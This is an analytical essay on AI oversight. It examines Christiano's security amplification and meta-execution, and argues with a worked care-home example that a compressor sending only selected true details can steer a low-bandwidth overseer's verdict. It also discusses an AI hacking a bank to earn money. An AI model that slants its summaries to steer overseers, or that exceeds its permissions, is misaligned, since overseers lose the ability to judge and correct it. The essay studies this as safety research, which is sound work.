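# Selective Summaries as a Way to Manipulate an Overseer Who Sees Only Compressed Context

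## Why an overseer would be shown only short messages

In AI safety, an overseer is a trusted person or model that decides whether an AI system's action or answer is acceptable. A capable system can draw on far more material than any overseer could read, and some of that material may be dangerous to read because it could trick, threaten or persuade the reader. Some proposals therefore restrict the overseer to very short messages. A compressor must then turn the full context (all the details the overseer would weigh if it could see them) into a short message, and it has some freedom in choosing which true details to include. If the verdict depends on that choice, the compressor can steer the overseer without telling it anything false, even if the overseer's judgment is sound.

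The argument for showing an overseer only short messages comes mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who published a first version in October 2016. The argument is part of a training method called iterated distillation and amplification and makes little sense apart from it.

### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means answering a hard question by having many copies of an overseer each handle a small part of it. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up reasoning tasks, gives an example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A person, H, has to work out 351 × 5019. H can ask copies of H smaller questions, and those copies can ask further copies, up to a fixed total number of calls. One copy could multiply 351 by 5000 and another 351 by 19, so that the first H only has to add 1,755,000 and 6,669. Together they get the answer,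 though each does only an easy part of the work.

A tree of question-answerers is slow, so in distillation engineers train a single model to imitate the tree's answers, or to earn its approval, at closer to the speed of one member. They then use copies of the trained model to build a new tree that can take on harder questions, and train another model on that tree. They hope that after many rounds the model will still do what the original overseer would have wanted. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), stresses that the goal is only an agent about as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm, with no guarantee that it will never misread its instructions or do something catastrophic.

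### What counts as an attack

Such a tree depends on the copies being "corrigible", Christiano's term for being honest, forthcoming with useful information and willing to follow instructions. A copy may fail to be corrigible by chance, say on one day in a million, and a large group of other copies can probably make up for it. But a particular input, which Christiano calls an attack, may make every copy fail. Redundancy doesn't help against an attack, because ten copies that see the same irresistible argument for sabotage will all be persuaded by it.

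The inputs he worried about include threats, bugs in the interface through which a person gives a judgment, arguments far more convincing than they deserve to be, a thought experiment that makes someone panic and answer irrationally, and a phrase that happens to make the reader malfunction. Saunders also lists blackmail and human adversarial examples, the counterpart of the altered pictures that make an image classifier fail. A compromised copy can pass the same message on to others. The more copies a problem needs, the more likely it is that at least one will receive such a message.

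These problems can arise without an adversary. Optimising a system hard for human approval is in effect a search for whatever wins approval, and Christiano expected such a search to find inputs on which human judgment is unreasonable. A model that learns to imitate the human will inherit the same weaknesses.

Christiano admitted that it is unclear what counts as an attack. He imagined an argument that convinces a copy, which then reviews an abstract outline of why it was convinced, finds that convincing too, and so on at every further level. Splitting up the work would never make such an argument harder to find. Yet he wasn't sure it should count as an attack, because an argument that survives so much scrutiny looks a lot like a good one. This uncertainty matters for selective summaries because an overseer who reasons carefully from a slanted set of true details could recheck its reasoning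 any number of times and find no faulty step.

### Breaking queries down

Christiano uses "security amplification" to mean combining copies of an individual into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The method needs some measure of how complex a query is. Suppose the simplest attack on an individual has complexity kᴬ, and the group can break queries into simpler ones down to a minimum complexity, k⁰. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the group can divide an input complex enough to contain an attack into pieces that are all too simple to be one. A successful attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. Building a group out of such groups makes the simplest attack more complex again, and the hope is that repeating this eventually makes an attack infeasible to find.

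Complexity here is not length. Christiano imagined asking a well-meaning person to produce a query at random, by any mixture of methods the person likes: sometimes a random string, sometimes a question about an event in the person's own life, and half of the time a sub-question that comes up in the course of answering some other random query. Write µ(Q) for the probability that this process produces the query Q. The complexity of Q is then

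k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

The longer one would expect to wait for a query to turn up, the more complex it is. With logarithms to base 2, each extra bit of complexity doubles the expected wait, so a query that appears once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that appears once in a million has about 20.

The rule about sub-questions is the most important one. Someone might ask "When did X happen?" while working out whether X helped to cause the Great Depression, whether X was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or many other things. Each of these inquiries gives the random process another way to reach the question. If every query has N sub-questions, the probability of a given sub-question is at least the summed probability of all the queries that could have led to it, divided by 2N. The sub-question is therefore more probable, and therefore simpler, than the query it came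 from if that query accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum. In other words, nobody should be able to guess the original query from the sub-question with any confidence. With N = 16, each sub-question has to omit about 5 bits of information about its origin, because 2N = 32 = 2^5.

So what makes a piece safe to read, on this account, is that it has lost much of its context.

Christiano offered the definition as a placeholder and was sure that a better one existed. He also saw that cooperative members do not guarantee a cooperative group. A group deciding what to do for a user might first ask what the user's values are and then which action is best according to those values. Each step looks harmless, but together, as Saunders also warns, they produce an action optimised for an approximate and possibly wrong model of the user's values.

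### How short is short enough

Christiano based his guess at a safe level of complexity on how much people could test. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, writes about 200,000 in a year, and ten people write about two million. He thought that people deliberately looking for bad queries should find attacks between ten and a thousand times as often as random sampling would. A test equivalent to 100 million random queries is therefore feasible, and he would have been surprised if it turned up an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt fairly safe with 10⁸ queries and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, but did not know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

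These are intuitions about what a search would find, and the two numbers are very far apart. Even a clean result at the lower number would leave some of the rarest queries in the supposedly safe set unread, because a query with a probability of exactly one in 10⁸ has only about a 63 per cent chance of appearing in 10⁸ random draws.

In bits, 10⁸ possibilities come to about 27 and 10³⁰ to about 100. Saunders treats the two figures as sizes for the set of messages that an overseer may read. That is a fair reading, since no more than 10⁸ different queries can each have a probability of one in 10⁸ or higher. He then gives equivalents that are easier to picture:

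| Kind of message | Set of 10⁸ (about 27 bits) | Set of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of an arbitrary 4-bit greyscale image | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Words of an arbitrary phrase, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

The row for typical English is optimistic because it is based on under 3 bits per word, which is realistic only if a reader could largely predict each word from the ones before it. A word picked freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 13 bits. A message that reports something unexpected will therefore use up its bits faster than one that reports something routine, even though the unexpected detail is often the one an overseer most needs.

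### Two kinds of overseer

Readers of Christiano's posts could easily misunderstand what the overseers in the tree are like, and Saunders wrote his essay after revising his own understanding. He distinguishes two models. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who gets an input and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with it. This person may look at as much of the material as time allows, delegate parts of the job, and read what comes back. A low-bandwidth overseer may only process messages from a fixed finite set, and this limit applies to both the original question and every answer from another copy. It can forward material to other copies without looking at it.

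In the second model, if the set of possible messages is finite, somebody could record what the human does with each message and replace the human with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a very large number of lookup tables, consulting one another, could do some task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 queries per person per year, going through 10⁸ messages would take about 500 person-years, which is expensive but possible. Going through 10³⁰ would take about 5 × 10²⁴ person-years. The appeal of the smaller set is that people could in principle check every response.

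Showing a human overseer only short messages gives up most of what makes a human overseer attractive. People know many things that they cannot put into words and can apply only when they see a whole task, an objection that Saunders credits to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme. Christiano accepted that some abilities would be lost. If no copy may look at a whole French sentence, translations get worse, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He thought this might be tolerable if the system learned to make safe use of outside expertise, including human translators. He was also fairly hopeful about tasks that look hopeless at this scale, such as recognising a picture. In an informal game that Saunders reports, two debaters argued over what an image showed by making ever simpler claims (it's a cat because the ears are pointed, the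 left ear lies between two lines that meet at 60 degrees) until the dispute came down to a single pixel, which the judge was allowed to see. After three rounds Christiano believed that the honest side could win quite easily, though three rounds among acquaintances are weak evidence.

Saunders concluded that people had been combining the advantages of one model with the inventor's confidence in the other. High-bandwidth oversight looks feasible and draws on human common sense, but one corrupted copy could spoil the rest. Low-bandwidth oversight addresses this security worry, but before training anything, its designers must work out how to split tasks into tiny pieces safely and competently, and must make a good deal of philosophical reasoning explicit. He came away more nervous about the approach.

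### What became of the proposal

Christiano proposed doing the splitting with meta-execution, a form of amplification in which no copy sees the whole input and copies pass each other references to material they have not read. He later added a note to his 2016 post saying that the basic approach to security amplification still seemed plausible, but that it had become clear meta-execution could not work on its own.

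Interest seems to have faded after that. A commenter on the republished post asked why hardly anyone discussed security amplification or meta-execution any more, after searching the forum LessWrong and finding only one passing reference to either term in three years. The one reply came from a reader who thought the idea sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents and did not see why the bureaucracy would behave well. The dated list of later posts that link to Saunders's essay ends in February 2022. This is weak evidence of fading interest, since a revival under another name would not appear in the list.

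In a separate exchange about how to oversee a model during training, one participant raised a more practical doubt. This participant, who had written on corrigibility and wanted overseers to inspect a model's internals, thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive because developers who did without one would get more capable systems. The participant preferred to let the overseer read more and to filter out strange inputs. The other participant recalled that Christiano, when he last discussed the choice between the two kinds of overseer, had given them about even odds.

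High-bandwidth oversight still relies on a compressor. Saunders illustrates how such oversight could work without a finished theory of good decisions by describing a highly competent person who is given a summary of the relevant factors, prepared in advance. Even with a whole day to think, that person can weigh only the factors that the summary's writer judged relevant.

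## How choosing the details decides the verdict

The shorter a summary is, the more an overseer depends on whoever writes it. This report uses its own notation, worked example and arithmetic to show why, since no published source seems to set out the argument in this form.

### The argument in symbols

Let s be a situation, such as everything that matters about a care home that somebody proposes to close. The overseer may read only messages from a fixed set. Write T(s) for the permitted messages that are true of s, and H(m) for the verdict that the overseer gives after reading message m. The verdicts that a truthful compressor can obtain are then

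A(s) = {H(m) : m is in T(s)}.

If A(s) has only one member, the verdict is the same whichever true message the compressor sends. If A(s) has more than one, the compressor chooses the verdict by choosing which true message to send.

H depends only on the message, so it amounts to the lookup table that Saunders described in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Even if every entry in the table were the best verdict anyone could reach from its message alone, A(s) could still contain both approval and rejection.

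A message set is safe, in Christiano's sense, if no message in it corrupts the overseer. This condition applies to each message separately, whereas A(s) depends on how the verdicts on different messages compare, so a safe set guarantees nothing about A(s). Testers can find corruption by trying out a message, because the overseer's response to it is faulty, but steering involves no faulty response. A tester who reads "two residents fell at night" and sees the overseer respond sensibly would have to know the rest of s to see that anything had gone wrong. Christiano's imagined search through 100 million queries could therefore find no corrupting message even when a compressor can steer the overseer at will.

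Limiting the compressor to a smaller set of messages doesn't help much either. A yes-or-no verdict is one bit, and choosing one of 10⁸ messages can convey about 27. Even two messages are enough to steer the overseer if both can be true of the same situation and the overseer would respond to them differently. Shrinking the set therefore deprives the overseer of context long before it stops the compressor from choosing what to send.

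An overseer would be immune to this if A(s) had exactly one member in every situation. Suppose one home ought to close and another ought to stay open, but the message "the home loses money" is true of both. The overseer's verdict on that message belongs to A(s) for both homes, so an immune overseer must give both the same verdict. The same holds for any third home that shares a true message with either of them, for any home that shares one with the third, and so on. Because short messages tend to be true of a great many situations, an immune overseer would have to approve nearly every closure or reject nearly every one.

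Every way to avoid this changes the set-up. A rule could dictate which true message the compressor must send. The overseer could decline to give a verdict when it has too little evidence, or could allow for the fact that the details were chosen to persuade. The message could also state a conclusion ("on balance the home should stay open"), but then the compressor makes the value judgment and the overseer only approves it.

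### A care home with twelve details

Suppose an AI system proposes closing a small care home and the overseer must approve or reject it. The full context consists of twelve details. Each has a weight, which is positive if the detail favours closing, and the overseer approves if the weights add up to more than zero.

| Detail | Weight |
|---|---|
| The building fails fire-safety rules | +4 |
| Two residents had bad falls at night with no carer nearby | +3 |
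| The home loses money every month | +2 |
| A third of the beds are empty | +1 |
| A larger home in the county has free places | +1 |
| Six carers would lose their jobs | −1 |
| Most residents have lived there for over five years | −2 |
| Relatives live within walking distance and visit often | −2 |
| The larger home is an hour away by bus | −2 |
| The carers know how to calm the residents with dementia | −2 |
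| Several residents are too frail to move safely | −3 |
| The residents have asked to stay | −3 |

The details in favour sum to +11 and those against to −15. The total is −4, so an overseer with the full context would reject the closure.

Now suppose that only three of the twelve details get through, which is a realistic number for a set of 10⁸ messages. If designers drew up a catalogue of 800 details that might be true of some care home, it would contain about 85 million triples, which just fit in the set. Groups of four would need about 17 billion messages. Naming all twelve details would need a set of about 10²⁶ messages, which is much nearer to Christiano's unsafe figure of 10³⁰ than to his safe one. The figure of 800 is arbitrary, but even with a catalogue of only 100, a message could name no more than five details.

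In this example, the overseer also adds up the three details as if they were a fair sample. To get the home closed, a compressor sends the fire-safety failure, the falls and the monthly losses, which sum to +9. To keep it open, a compressor sends the residents' frailty, their request to stay and any one of the −2 details, which sum to −8. Both messages are true and the overseer adds correctly each time, but it reaches opposite verdicts.

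These two messages are not freaks. There are 220 ways to pick three details from twelve, and they divide as follows:

| Details favouring closure among the three | Triples | Approve | Reject | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 70 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| One | 105 | 4 | 89 | 12 |
| None | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 220 | 74 | 126 | 20 |

About a third of possible messages would lead the overseer to approve a closure that it would reject with the full context. A compressor can therefore avoid the most blatant selections and still have many misleading ones to choose from. Even a triple picked at random would lead to the right verdict only 57 per cent of the time.

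Even a long message can mislead the overseer. A compressor that has to show ten of the twelve details can hide the two that weigh −3, and the overseer approves because the rest sum to +2. Nine of the 66 ways of hiding two details lead to approval. A compressor that may hide only one detail cannot change the verdict, because hiding a −3 still leaves a total of −1. In general, a compressor that may hide k details can turn a rejection into an approval if the k heaviest details against the proposal add up to more than the margin of the rejection.

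When a summary can include most of the context, choosing the details can reverse the verdict only in fairly close cases. A three-detail limit puts lopsided cases at risk too. If a hundred more details of −1 each were added, the full total would fall to −104, but the best three would still sum to +9.

The example is invented and its weights are close to balanced, so it shows that steering is possible but doesn't show how often real cases allow it. If every detail counts against the closure, no selection of true details will win approval. But the value judgments that people think worth referring to an overseer usually have reasons on both sides.

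### Why value judgments are especially exposed

The care home example gives each detail the same weight whatever else is true. Many moral philosophers instead accept holism about reasons, the view that a fact may count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or against it, in another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with the example of a funny remark. The fact that a remark would be funny is normally a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, the offence may defeat that reason, so that the humour counts for nothing rather than being outweighed. An audience that will enjoy the joke "enables" the reason, an unduly sombre mood intensifies it, and other facts can weaken it.

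Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of holism, collected many such cases, and a Harvard seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), lists several. If I borrowed a book from you, I have a reason to return it to you, unless you stole it from the library. If I promised to do something, I have a reason to do it, unless somebody forced me to promise. The pleasure an action would bring is usually a reason to do it, but Dancy thought a child's pleasure in squashing worms was a reason against squashing them.

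In each case, one extra fact cancels or reverses the effect of the first. Similar facts could be added to the care home example. "A larger home in the county has free places" favours closure until the overseer learns that the places are free because families have been taking their relatives out. The residents' request to stay loses much of its force if the manager was in the room when they made it.

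This makes selection harder to police. Suppose a thirteenth detail is that a grant has already paid for the fire-safety work, which starts on Monday. On its own, the grant is no reason to close a home or keep it open, so its weight is zero, but it reduces the weight of the fire-safety detail from +4 to zero. Take a message that contains the fire-safety failure, the free places elsewhere and the frailty of the residents. Without the grant, these details add up to +2, so the overseer approves. With the grant taken into account, they add up to −2, and the overseer should reject. A rule requiring the compressor to pass on the weightiest details would leave the grant out because its own weight is zero.

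Not everyone accepts holism, and the handout sets out three ways to resist Dancy's cases. The first is to deny the intuition, as a hedonistic utilitarian would about the worms. The second is to treat many of the reasons as derivative and claim that only the basic reasons underneath them stay the same from case to case. The third, which the handout's author thinks matters most, is to say that Dancy has stated only part of the reason. On this view, the full reason to return the book is that I borrowed it from you and you rightfully own it, and this reason always favors returning it.

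A true detail can mislead an overseer reading short messages whether Dancy or his critics are right. On Dancy's view, no one can tell what a detail counts for without its context, and on his critics' view, the detail is only part of a longer reason.

The dispute does matter for remedies. Dancy argued that if one keeps adding background facts to a reason, it may grow to include nearly everything about the case. The handout's author doubts this, and found it hard to think of more than three or four such facts for any of Dancy's examples. Even three or four would be a burden here, because if each of the twelve details needed that many others to make its meaning clear, the full context would contain 48 to 60 details.

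Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, reply that reasons might depend on context in regular ways, with a finite list of facts that can defeat or enable each one. If so, designers could in principle require a compressor to send each reason together with whatever would defeat it. Particularists deny that such a list exists. On their view, as *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes it, no finite statement can capture when a feature gives rise to a reason or how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. If they are right, nobody can write a complete checklist for the compressor.

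Particularists would also object to adding up weights in the care home example, since addition is the kind of finite rule for combining reasons that they reject. Berker thinks this rejection creates a serious problem for them, because without such a rule it is unclear what it means for a fact to "count in favour" of anything. The formal argument doesn't depend on which side is right, because it requires only two true messages that lead to different verdicts, however the overseer reaches them.

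Most parties to this debate agree that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, a thesis called supervenience. The full context can therefore settle which verdict is right. A summary cannot always do so, because two situations may match in the three details that the overseer reads but differ in a fourth that changes which verdict is right.

Value judgments are also vulnerable because no later fact simply shows that the verdict was wrong. If a selective report persuades an engineer that a bridge is sound, the bridge may collapse and show that the report was misleading. But after a selective report persuades an overseer to close a care home, the outcomes (some residents settled in elsewhere, one died in the first month, the county saved money) are more details that somebody has to weigh. If they reach the overseer through the same compressor, they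 can be reported just as selectively.

This point has limits, because many value judgments rest partly on predictions that can turn out false, such as whether frail residents would survive the move. An overseer who later sees the omitted details can also withdraw the verdict, but that correction depends on reading the full context, which the limit on messages prevents.

### Whether a true message can manipulate

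Someone might object that this isn't manipulation, because everything in the summary was true, the overseer reasoned from it freely, and every summary has to leave something out.

The philosopher Hugh Breakey has examined a close relative of this case. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would take as a reason to doubt her pro-choice position. She thinks that he would be mistaken to do so, and keeps quiet about them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

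1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of a thesis.
2. The persuader believes that the thesis is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of some true evidence that the listener might take to count heavily against the thesis.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this evidence out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

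Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob even if everything she says is true and her argument is valid, because Bob would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant and has not agreed to anything less. Breakey adds that Bob can't protect himself by stepping back and thinking more calmly, since the manipulation works through his reasoning. It also isn't enough to say that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs, because he can't know what he hasn't heard.

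Breakey's persuader is sincere, but a compressor might be insincere, or might have no beliefs or aims in any ordinary sense. Breakey says that an argument which fails one of his conditions may still be wrong, so his account doesn't clear an insincere compressor. It also leaves open whether to call a system with no intentions manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds no agreed definition of the word. Some philosophers require that the influence bypass the target's reasoning, which would exclude the case of a careful overseer who draws a conclusion from three true details. Others count an influence as manipulation if it deliberately fails to track the reasons that apply, even if the target reasons well. Robert Noggle's account includes drawing too much of someone's attention to what matters less. The encyclopedia also recognises that choosing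 which accurate information to present, in a nutrition label or an advertisement, might be enough to manipulate.

So the objection is wrong as a general claim about true statements, and only a question about intent remains. Steering, in the sense of A(s) having more than one member, doesn't depend on intent, so a compressor that picks details out of habit still decides the verdict.

Limited space is a better excuse. Breakey accepts that a persuader who puts the most telling points first and then runs out of room has a strong defence against the charge of manipulation. He thinks this defence is weaker in long or repeated exchanges, because the persuader had a chance at some point to mention the missing evidence. A compressor with 27 bits can cite lack of room for every message it sends. That excuse is much less convincing across thousands of messages, but an overseer who judges each message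 separately has no chance to notice.

Some defenders of "nudges", subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, argue that a doctor has to describe an operation somehow, as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate, so choosing the description deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into each other, and a man takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. He can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a compressor has to leave out most of the details, but that doesn't excuse leaving out the ones that would have changed the verdict.

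Of Breakey's conditions, the one about expectations matters most for the design of oversight. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some things from them, and customers know that a salesperson will not list a product's faults. Breakey thinks it is harder to call these cases manipulation, partly because people who know they are not getting the full story can look for it elsewhere. One could also warn an overseer that a summary is incomplete. But a low-bandwidth overseer may not read the file, so it would lack the remedy that makes such a warning useful to a customer.

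In his 2016 post, Christiano suggested that someone has evaluated an argument incorrectly if, given a full understanding of the evaluation process, they wouldn't think they should have been persuaded. A steered verdict passes this test if the process includes only the overseer's own steps, since the sum was right. It fails if the process also includes how the compressor picked the three details, because an overseer who knew that the compressor had picked them to produce approval would no longer trust the total. Breakey applies a similar "sunlight test" to rational manipulation, which cannot work if the listener understands and consents to it.

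### What bandwidth limits were for

Another reply is that nobody meant short messages to prevent steering, and the record supports this. In the same 2016 post, Christiano wrote that security amplification could not directly protect an overseer from the agent it is training, or substitute for "informed oversight", in which the overseer knows enough about what the agent did, and why, to judge it properly. He reasoned that security amplification already depends on informed oversight, because distillation needs it and without distillation the work required would grow exponentially from round to round. He also warned that the method would remove only the vulnerabilities that come from the human, leaving any that the learning process introduces.

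It would therefore be unfair to say that steering refutes security amplification, which was a proposal about corruption. But this doesn't make a low-bandwidth overseer's verdicts any more reliable. Anyone who relies on them needs a separate defence against selective messages. The limit on messages makes that defence harder to build, because informed oversight requires an overseer who knows a great deal about the case, and security amplification doesn't let any individual reader see much of it.

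Christiano's scheme can reconcile the two only if the group as a whole is well informed even though no single member is. Some members must then decide what to pass on to others. Christiano assumed that these members would be corrigible, and a compressor that volunteers useful information would not hide the residents' frailty to get a home closed. In that case, the compressor's corrigibility is what protects against steering, and the length of the messages adds no protection.

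Good character may not be enough either, because deciding what is useful is a value judgment. Suppose one honest compressor thinks physical safety matters most. It reports the fire-safety failure, the falls and the residents' frailty, which sum to +4, so the overseer closes the home. Another honest compressor cares most about people's wishes and attachments. It reports the residents' request to stay, their years in the home and the visits from relatives, which sum to −7, so the overseer keeps the home open.

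## When the compressor is built from copies of the overseer

Those two honest compressors disagreed because they had different values. Christiano's design seems to rule this out because copies of the trusted overseer do all the compressing. Each copy reads a small piece of the material, so the copies leave out only what the overseer would. Christiano and his critics were arguing about corruption and don't seem to have offered this as an answer to steering, but it is probably the best answer within the proposal.

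### How meta-execution works

Ought explains the need for meta-execution with the example of sorting a list of a million elements. If copies had to write out in full whatever they passed to each other, nobody could even hand the list to the first copy. Meta-execution solves this with pointers, which are references that a copy can pass on without reading what they refer to.

In meta-execution, a message consists of some text plus pointers to other messages or to other copies. A tree of such messages can represent something of any size. The first copy sees only the top message, which might contain the question "What should an agent in state A do after receiving input B?", where A and B are pointers. The copy can do four things: follow a pointer and read its contents, start a new copy, send a copy a message and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. Each pointer followed and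 each message sent uses one unit of a budget (Christiano's example is a billion units), and the budget for any help a copy requests comes out of its own. A copy that runs out must reply immediately, even if only to say that it needs more.

To show how this could protect a reader, Christiano imagined an overseer who breaks down on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a copy of the overseer receives only a pointer to a string of characters. It has the string split into words and gives each word to a separate copy, which sees only that word and can answer questions about it. Other copies then work out the meaning in abstract terms: something has a certain property, the property is not doing a certain activity, and so on. The group might understand the sentence without any member seeing the three words together.

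Wei Dai asked to see this done on a real sentence and supplied an ambiguous one, about some of the undisciplined children in a class being unable to sit still. Read literally, it means that only some of the undisciplined children were restless. It could also mean that the class had some undisciplined children, who tended to be restless. In Christiano's sketch, a copy tries each of the 19 ways to cut the 20-word sentence in two, asks other copies for the most plausible meanings of each half, and then asks how plausible each combination is. This produces the literal reading. Christiano thought the copies would have to go a lot deeper to find the other reading, and wasn't sure they could do it without searching a very large database or checking nearby meanings that a writer might have confused with the literal one.

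In this example, a copy asks for the most plausible meanings and gets back a short list, and the copies above it work from that list without anyone hiding the second meaning.

### Who chooses the facts

Christiano also gave sample queries to show how a person could do useful work on inputs small enough to be safe. One was "List some facts that relate X, Y, and Z". When X, Y and Z were humans, age and the ocean, his sample answer was that young humans do not know how to swim in the ocean.

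Many other facts relate humans, age and the ocean, and the word "some" lets whoever answers choose among them. If X, Y and Z are the care home's residents, their safety and the proposed closure, two copies might give different answers that are both true and responsive. One might answer that two residents had bad falls at night with no carer nearby, which has a weight of +3 in the earlier table. The other might answer that several residents are too frail to move safely, which has a weight of −3.

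The copy that asks a question also influences what gets reported, since a query about residents, safety and closure is unlikely to bring back the monthly losses or the residents' request to stay. Many such choices shape the short message that reaches the top of the tree, and none of the copies that made them had read the whole file. The top copy still reads only one of several possible true messages that would have led it to different verdicts.

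A defender could reply that the copies needn't select anything. A copy could read each of the twelve details and assign it a weight, other copies could add up the weights, and the top copy would receive the correct total of −4. This improves on a three-detail message, and it works whenever the reasons can be weighed separately and summed.

Weighing details one at a time can fail when one detail changes how much another matters. Suppose the file also shows that the manager was in the room when the residents asked to stay, and that a specialist ambulance service could move the frail residents safely. If these facts cancel the two weights of −3, the correct total is +2 and the home should close. Neither fact is a reason for or against closure on its own, so copies that weigh the details one at a time would still report −4.

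To catch this, some copy has to check each detail against the rest of the file for anything that cancels it. A budget of a billion units could cover the about two million pairs in a file of 2,000 details, but not the about 1.3 billion groups of three. Christiano didn't regard the size of the tree as a constraint, since he expected the full tree to be exorbitantly large and required only that a trained model could learn the subtasks about as easily as the task itself. But a model that can't make a billion comparisons has to guess which ones are worth making, and these guesses are also judgments of relevance.

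### What an attacker would have to overcome

Christiano hoped for security because what most copies read depends on both the input to the whole system, which an attacker may control, and the work of the copies themselves, who try to avoid producing messages they couldn't handle. The copies can treat the input with suspicion and make some of their choices at random. An attacker who knows the fatal phrase can't simply send it, but has to engineer a situation in which the copies are likely to produce it themselves, despite their efforts to be unpredictable. Christiano thought this would be quite a bit harder, but he didn't know whether meta-execution could work at all, and he admitted that even if it did, it would be hard to tell whether it made the system more secure.

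Randomness is a reasonable defence against a rare phrase, because a small change in wording avoids the phrase. It is less useful against someone trying to steer the verdict with true details. Suppose the care home's owner wants to close it and makes sure that each of the five details in favour appears in four documents, while each of the seven against appears in one. A copy that picks an entry at random now has a 74 per cent chance of picking one that favours closure, up from 42 per cent. The copies could merge the duplicates, but they would first have to decide which entries report the same thing. For example, an inspector's note and a relative's letter about the same fall might count as one detail or two.

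Christiano suggested further checks for arguments that rely on a bare intuition, such as asking copies many random variants of the question and treating each reaction as only one piece of evidence. Asking for "some facts" in ten different ways would probably produce a fuller list. But these checks work best on quirks of wording. Any slant the copies share would remain, and it would distort the same choices that were supposed to be the defence.

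### Judging relevance with little context

Unless a copy knows that somebody is treating the residents' frailty as a reason against closure, it can't tell that the ambulance service matters. It can ask, but the copy that answers must decide what to mention, and may have to ask a third copy what is relevant to that. The questions end when they become so simple that answering them takes no judgment. By then the copies have already made the value judgment in pieces, and none of them had the context to make it well.

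Christiano's security argument makes this worse. It works only if nobody can guess the original query from a sub-question, but whether a detail is relevant depends on the original query. The better a sub-question conceals its purpose, the less information a copy has for deciding which facts would serve that purpose. A copy could follow pointers back towards the original query, but it would then be reading the context that the scheme was meant to keep from it.

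Small biases can also compound. Suppose a file holds 1,000 details in favour of a proposal and 1,000 of equal weight against it, and passes through ten levels of copies, each of which drops about half of what it receives. Each copy leans slightly towards approval, so it passes on a favourable detail 55 per cent of the time and an unfavourable one 45 per cent of the time. On average, about 2.5 favourable details and 0.3 unfavourable ones reach the overseer. About 88 per cent of the details that get through therefore favour the proposal, although the file was evenly balanced.

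No copy in this example is corrupt, and a reviewer who looked at any single choice would find nothing wrong with it. Because the copies all come from one overseer, they are likely to lean the same way, so adding more of them doesn't help. Many of the leanings would cancel out if each copy had its own. The percentages are invented, and a group whose members deliberately looked for missing objections might keep the slant small. A tester could also detect a 55 per cent leaning with about 400 choices, but would need to know which side each detail favoured, which often depends on the rest of the file.

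### Knowledge that works only on whole tasks

The proposal's own reply assumes that a copy reading a fragment has the same judgment as the overseer reading the whole file. Dai's objection that people can apply some of their knowledge only to whole tasks is a reason to doubt this. He suspected that such knowledge includes a person's sense of what it means to be helpful.

When he examined how he helps someone, he found that he builds a model of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, uses it to work out what the request means, and then balances the request against the person's values and the need to keep them in control. He couldn't spell out most of the information, procedure or judgment involved. An overseer who sees only fragments can't apply this knowledge, and he expected such an overseer to be far too literal. For example, a reader with a shallow grasp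 of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence has a second meaning, so never thinks to ask about it.

Deciding which facts to pass on seems to depend heavily on this sort of knowledge. An experienced social worker reading the whole file may stop at a remark about who was in the room without being able to say what rule made it stand out. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* similarly concludes that, under low-bandwidth oversight in general, the AI would learn from reasoning that people had made explicit rather than from how they actually think.

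Christiano's first two answers, described earlier, were to accept the loss and to let the system draw on outside expertise. He called the result an "impoverished overseer" that could respond only to the billion most common queries, and hoped that enough copies of it could still do sophisticated work.

Dai raised two objections to learning from outside sources. First, if the copies contribute little besides following literal instructions, it is unclear why anyone should use them instead of training a model on the outside sources directly. Second, a system that learns from outside experts in large pieces risks corrupting them and then learning from their corrupted judgment, while a system that learns in small pieces misses the knowledge that appears only in whole tasks. The same dilemma applies to summaries. An expert deciding which details matter must either read the file, with the risks the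 scheme was designed to avoid, or read a selection someone else made.

Another participant pointed out that copies may have little time to think during a task, but people can prepare them at length beforehand. Researchers could write an overseer's manual, with a checklist of ways small queries go wrong, and try to trick the overseers before relying on them. Dai replied that people who follow such a manual without using their own understanding are "human transistors", and asked why not just write the algorithm. Christiano answered that amplification could make an impossibly slow algorithm practical, and that even on small inputs a person can do much more than hand-written code.

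### Failures of competence

Christiano's third answer was that such errors are not failures of corrigibility. Dai imagined an AI that is asked to make some money and hacks into a bank undetected, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano thought this would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI had avoided detection because it expected the user to correct it, but that an AI that misjudges what its user wants is making a mistake, as a well-meaning human assistant might. He thought a competent system would avoid this particular mistake and that subtle, well-meant errors with catastrophic results would be rare.

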